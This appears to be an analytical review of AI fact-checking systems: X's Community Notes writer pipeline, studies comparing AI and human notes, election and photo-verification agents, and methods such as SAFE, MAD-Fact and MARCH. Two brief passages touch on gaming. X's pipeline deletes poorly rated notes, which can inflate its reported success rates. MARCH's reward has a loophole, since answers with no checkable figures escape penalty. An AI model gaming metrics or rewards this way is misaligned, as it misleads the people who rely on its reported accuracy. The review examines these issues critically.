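$H$, $N$ and $U$ are the numbers of an account's notes that are Helpful, Not Helpful and undecided. $U$ excludes notes with fewer than ten ratings. An account with 15 Helpful notes, 5 Not Helpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can write up to 50 notes a day. At 20%, it can write the maximum of 500.

X runs the largest of these accounts itself, using a pipeline called the Community Writer:

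1. A small model predicts which posts could earn a Helpful note. It drops 83% of the posts in the largest feed.
2. Two versions of X's Grok model search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one.
3. A scoring model picks the best draft from each version. Further models reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed, resemble recent failures, or cite a source whose pictures do not match those in the post.
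4. After submission, a program reads the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

AgentFact lacks the picture check in step 3. If a note says that a photograph is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same image. Most of the other filters, though, predict what raters will like, so a correct note that would annoy one side is unlikely to pass them.

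In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all notes proposed that month and 52% of those rated Helpful, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

*Briefing* (2026), a newsletter item that the researcher Renée DiResta co-wrote for Indicator, reports that six accounts belonging to X wrote more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all Helpful notes. Outsiders did not know at first that X owned these accounts. X created the programme partly so that the company would not decide what counts as misinformation. Its software now proposes most of the notes readers see, although people still approve each one.

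The team says that its writer faces the same rules and uses the same interface as any other. DiResta and her co-authors object that X's engineers can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders pay. Both statements can be true, and the cost matters when a writer produces 66 drafts for each note that appears.

Helpful notes from writers other than X's accounts seem to have fallen by roughly 16% in the year after AI writers arrived, even though the daily total rose by 86%. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the new total, everyone else, including other AI accounts, wrote 0.45 × 1.86, or about 0.84 times the old total. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as additional to human ones because the total rose, but the fall among other writers suggests otherwise. Human contributors may be leaving posts to the AI, or they may have lost interest for other reasons.

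### Are the AI notes any good?

Published acceptance rates for AI-written Community Notes conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, found that 18.0% of 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026 became Helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. *Briefing* puts the rate for X's six accounts in September 2026 at about 9%, counting deleted notes. That is in line with other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers.

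Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one AI writer they had built. Grok 4 Fast researched each post, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Li and Bakker published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
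| Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Undecided | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Helpful, as a share of decided notes | 92% | 81% |

The AI trails in the top row and leads in the bottom one. R Street's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* uses a measure like the one in the bottom row, the share of fully reviewed notes that succeed, and reports 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. This kind of measure excludes the large majority of notes, which never get a decision. A writer can also raise its score by deleting notes before they become Not Helpful, as X's pipeline does.

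The comparison in the top row is unfair to the AI for a different reason. Li and Bakker's AI writer could write a note only after users had flagged a post, so 66% of the human notes came first on posts that had both kinds. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker also compared 108,169 individual ratings, counting helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones, which is within the margin of error. The difference matters because a note needs approval from both sides. Among people who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI and 13.2% favoured the human.

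The acceptance of a note doesn't show that it is accurate, and there is little evidence on accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. In Li and Bakker's data, raters who had criticisms marked AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24.0% versus 22.6%). These ratings are volunteers' opinions, and no expert checked the notes against their sources.

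The AI's clearest weakness was judging what to check, which benchmarks rarely test. Critical raters marked 36.6% of AI notes as not needed, compared with 25.7% of human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker's pipeline had no reverse image search and no detector for AI-generated images.

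### What stops a correct note

DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she describes how several models choose posts, draft notes and check one another's work before she approves each note for submission. She does not report an acceptance rate, but her account shows where the system gets stuck in practice.

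Claims about polling hours or voter ID are fairly easy to check because official sites give the answer. However, many state and local government sites block automated visitors, as do social networks. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, the bot cannot read the explanation until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. Tests that use a knowledge store do not measure this delay.

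Other rumours concern something that has only just happened, such as a video that seems to show a poll worker doing something strange. More rounds of searching cannot help with these, because someone with local knowledge first has to find out what happened, and the officials who could do so are busy on election day.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a note appears, either. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer claimed that changes in the Associated Press's vote counts proved officials were rigging the count against candidate Spencer Pratt. The AP, the governor and law enforcement disputed this, and fact-checkers covered it quickly. Both people and AI accounts proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. DiResta sees this as a tradeoff of requiring consensus, which makes notes more credible but often blocks them on the most partisan subjects.

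Most notes are blocked or slow to appear. *Briefing* found that 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred. AI writers can shorten only the part of the delay spent writing the note. On posts that also had a note from another writer, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

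### Eighty-two photographs overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield describes tuning a fact-checking agent on a couple of hundred examples, then running it overnight on 82 new photographs from X. He reviewed the results in the morning and called them brilliant, "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process.

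One photograph supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found a company announcement dating the Xbox version to June 2005. In another case, it traced a picture of the actor John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which he wore different clothes but held the same paper beside the same white car.

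These cases show that an agent can find the original of a doctored picture and combine clues that a person might miss. That goes further than AgentFact, which failed to identify the photograph of the sentencing rally. Caulfield published the links, so readers can check the examples.

His review cannot show how often the agent is wrong. He built the system, chose which cases to print, and judged the answers after reading the agent's arguments for them, so convincing wrong answers would be the hardest for him to notice. He gives no count of errors, and no one checked the same photographs independently. Even if he had found no errors in 82 checks, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%, by the usual 95% standard.

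There is also no comparison with an ordinary chatbot given the same photographs. Many of the agent's answers drew on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Some of this reuse would count as leakage in a benchmark, but Caulfield is right that it is normal and valuable in practice, where the aim is to answer the question rather than measure ability.

The *San Andreas* picture was obviously AI-generated and carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some image generators add. Caulfield's software could not read the watermark, so the agent deduced that the picture was AI-generated, which a SynthID check would have shown in about thirty seconds. He added such checks by hand in a few cases, and he says the agent's work still needs human validation.

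### Do people trust a machine's verdict?

Accurate automated verdicts will achieve little if readers distrust them. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed 291 people in the United States six news headlines as simulated social-media posts. Each post had a label attributing the fact-check to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. The label came with contradicting evidence, a remark about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

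Overall, participants trusted AI and humans about equally. They assumed that AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and the researchers argue that these beliefs offset each other. Participants trusted AI more for spotting warning signs in a post and humans more for piecing together evidence from several sources. They also preferred some explanation to none.

The experiment measured reactions to a label rather than to a real system's work, and a difference may still exist even though none was clear among 291 people. The division of trust is still awkward for these systems, because multi-agent pipelines are built to piece together evidence. Li and Bakker's result is more encouraging, since raters on X could see that a note came from an AI and still rated such notes slightly higher on average.

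### Checking what language models write

These systems can also check text that a language model has produced. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of statements that no fact-checker has reviewed. SAFE, from 2024, splits a long answer into single facts and has a model check each one with web searches. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. Those figures would put its accuracy at about 93% at most, or lower if SAFE and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake.

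MAD-Fact replaces SAFE's single checker with a panel of agents. A "clerk" agent splits the answer into claims and drops those that can't be verified, such as advice. Three agents with roles such as critic, news author and scientist then debate each remaining claim for two rounds. They can read one another's arguments and search the web, and they decide by majority vote. Each claim therefore takes at least six model calls, not counting splitting or searching.

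Ning and colleagues report that MAD-Fact, a debate system, had the best F1 in eight of ten comparisons with SAFE and FIRE, including two ties, when GPT-4o-mini (2024) was the backbone. FIRE searches only when its confidence is low. MAD-Fact lost both comparisons on the largest test set (631 claims), where its F1 on false claims was 0.67 against SAFE's 0.74. Its clearest win was on false claims in FELM-WK, at 0.64 against 0.53 for FIRE. With GPT-4o as the backbone, MAD-Fact had the best F1 in only six of ten comparisons.

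Ning and colleagues also tried ending the debate whenever the three agents agreed in the first round. This version did worse, mainly because the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and had no later round to correct it. Agreement among copies of one model is a weak reason to stop, as is a model's confidence in its own verdict.

Counting errors also treats all facts as equally important. Suppose two models are asked to name China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population, while the other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contains one false statement, but the second is useless. MAD-Fact gives a fact more weight the more often it appears in reference answers from several strong models. The weighted scores correlated with human judgements at 0.70, but a fact missing from all the reference answers gets no credit.

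*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into training, with one model playing three roles. The Solver answers a question from a set of retrieved documents. The Proposer turns that answer into short questions, each paired with the claim the answer made. The Checker then answers those questions from the documents alone, without seeing what the Solver wrote. If the documents give a company's revenue as 4.2 million and the Solver writes 4.8 million, the Proposer asks what the revenue was, the Checker answers 4.2 million, and the mismatch reveals the error.

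Hiding the Solver's answer matters because a checker that reads a fluent answer first tends to agree with it. The reward is strict:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if every claim matches the Checker's answer}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One wrong figure lowers the reward as much as ten do. Training uses this reward to adjust the model as both Solver and Checker, without human labels. The developers focused on numbers, which models often miscopy. The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B (2024) before and after training.

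| Test | Before | After training on biomedical questions | After training on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench (faithfulness to documents) | 55.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| FACTS Grounding (faithfulness to one long document) | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |
| ContextualJudgeBench (judging others' answers) | 29.7 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

The gains are large, but the scores are somewhat inflated because Li, Zhang and colleagues saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the highest average on the test benchmarks. A strict reward averaged 61.3 across seven tests, compared with 55.5 for a reward proportional to the number of errors.

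Training on the Checker's answers as well as the Solver's helped most on questions that require combining several documents. After training on biomedical questions, average accuracy on three sets of these questions was 35.7% with both and 29.2% with the Solver's alone. Training on both did not always improve faithfulness. After training on general questions, the score on FACTS Grounding was 76.6 with both and 80.1 with the Solver's alone.

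MARCH rewards agreement with the documents, so a model trained this way will repeat any false claims they contain. The Solver and Checker are the same model, and if both misread a table in the same way, the mistake earns full reward. The formula also has a loophole, since an answer with no checkable figures contains no mismatches. Li, Zhang and colleagues discuss how a model might exploit the reward and offer a preliminary remedy.
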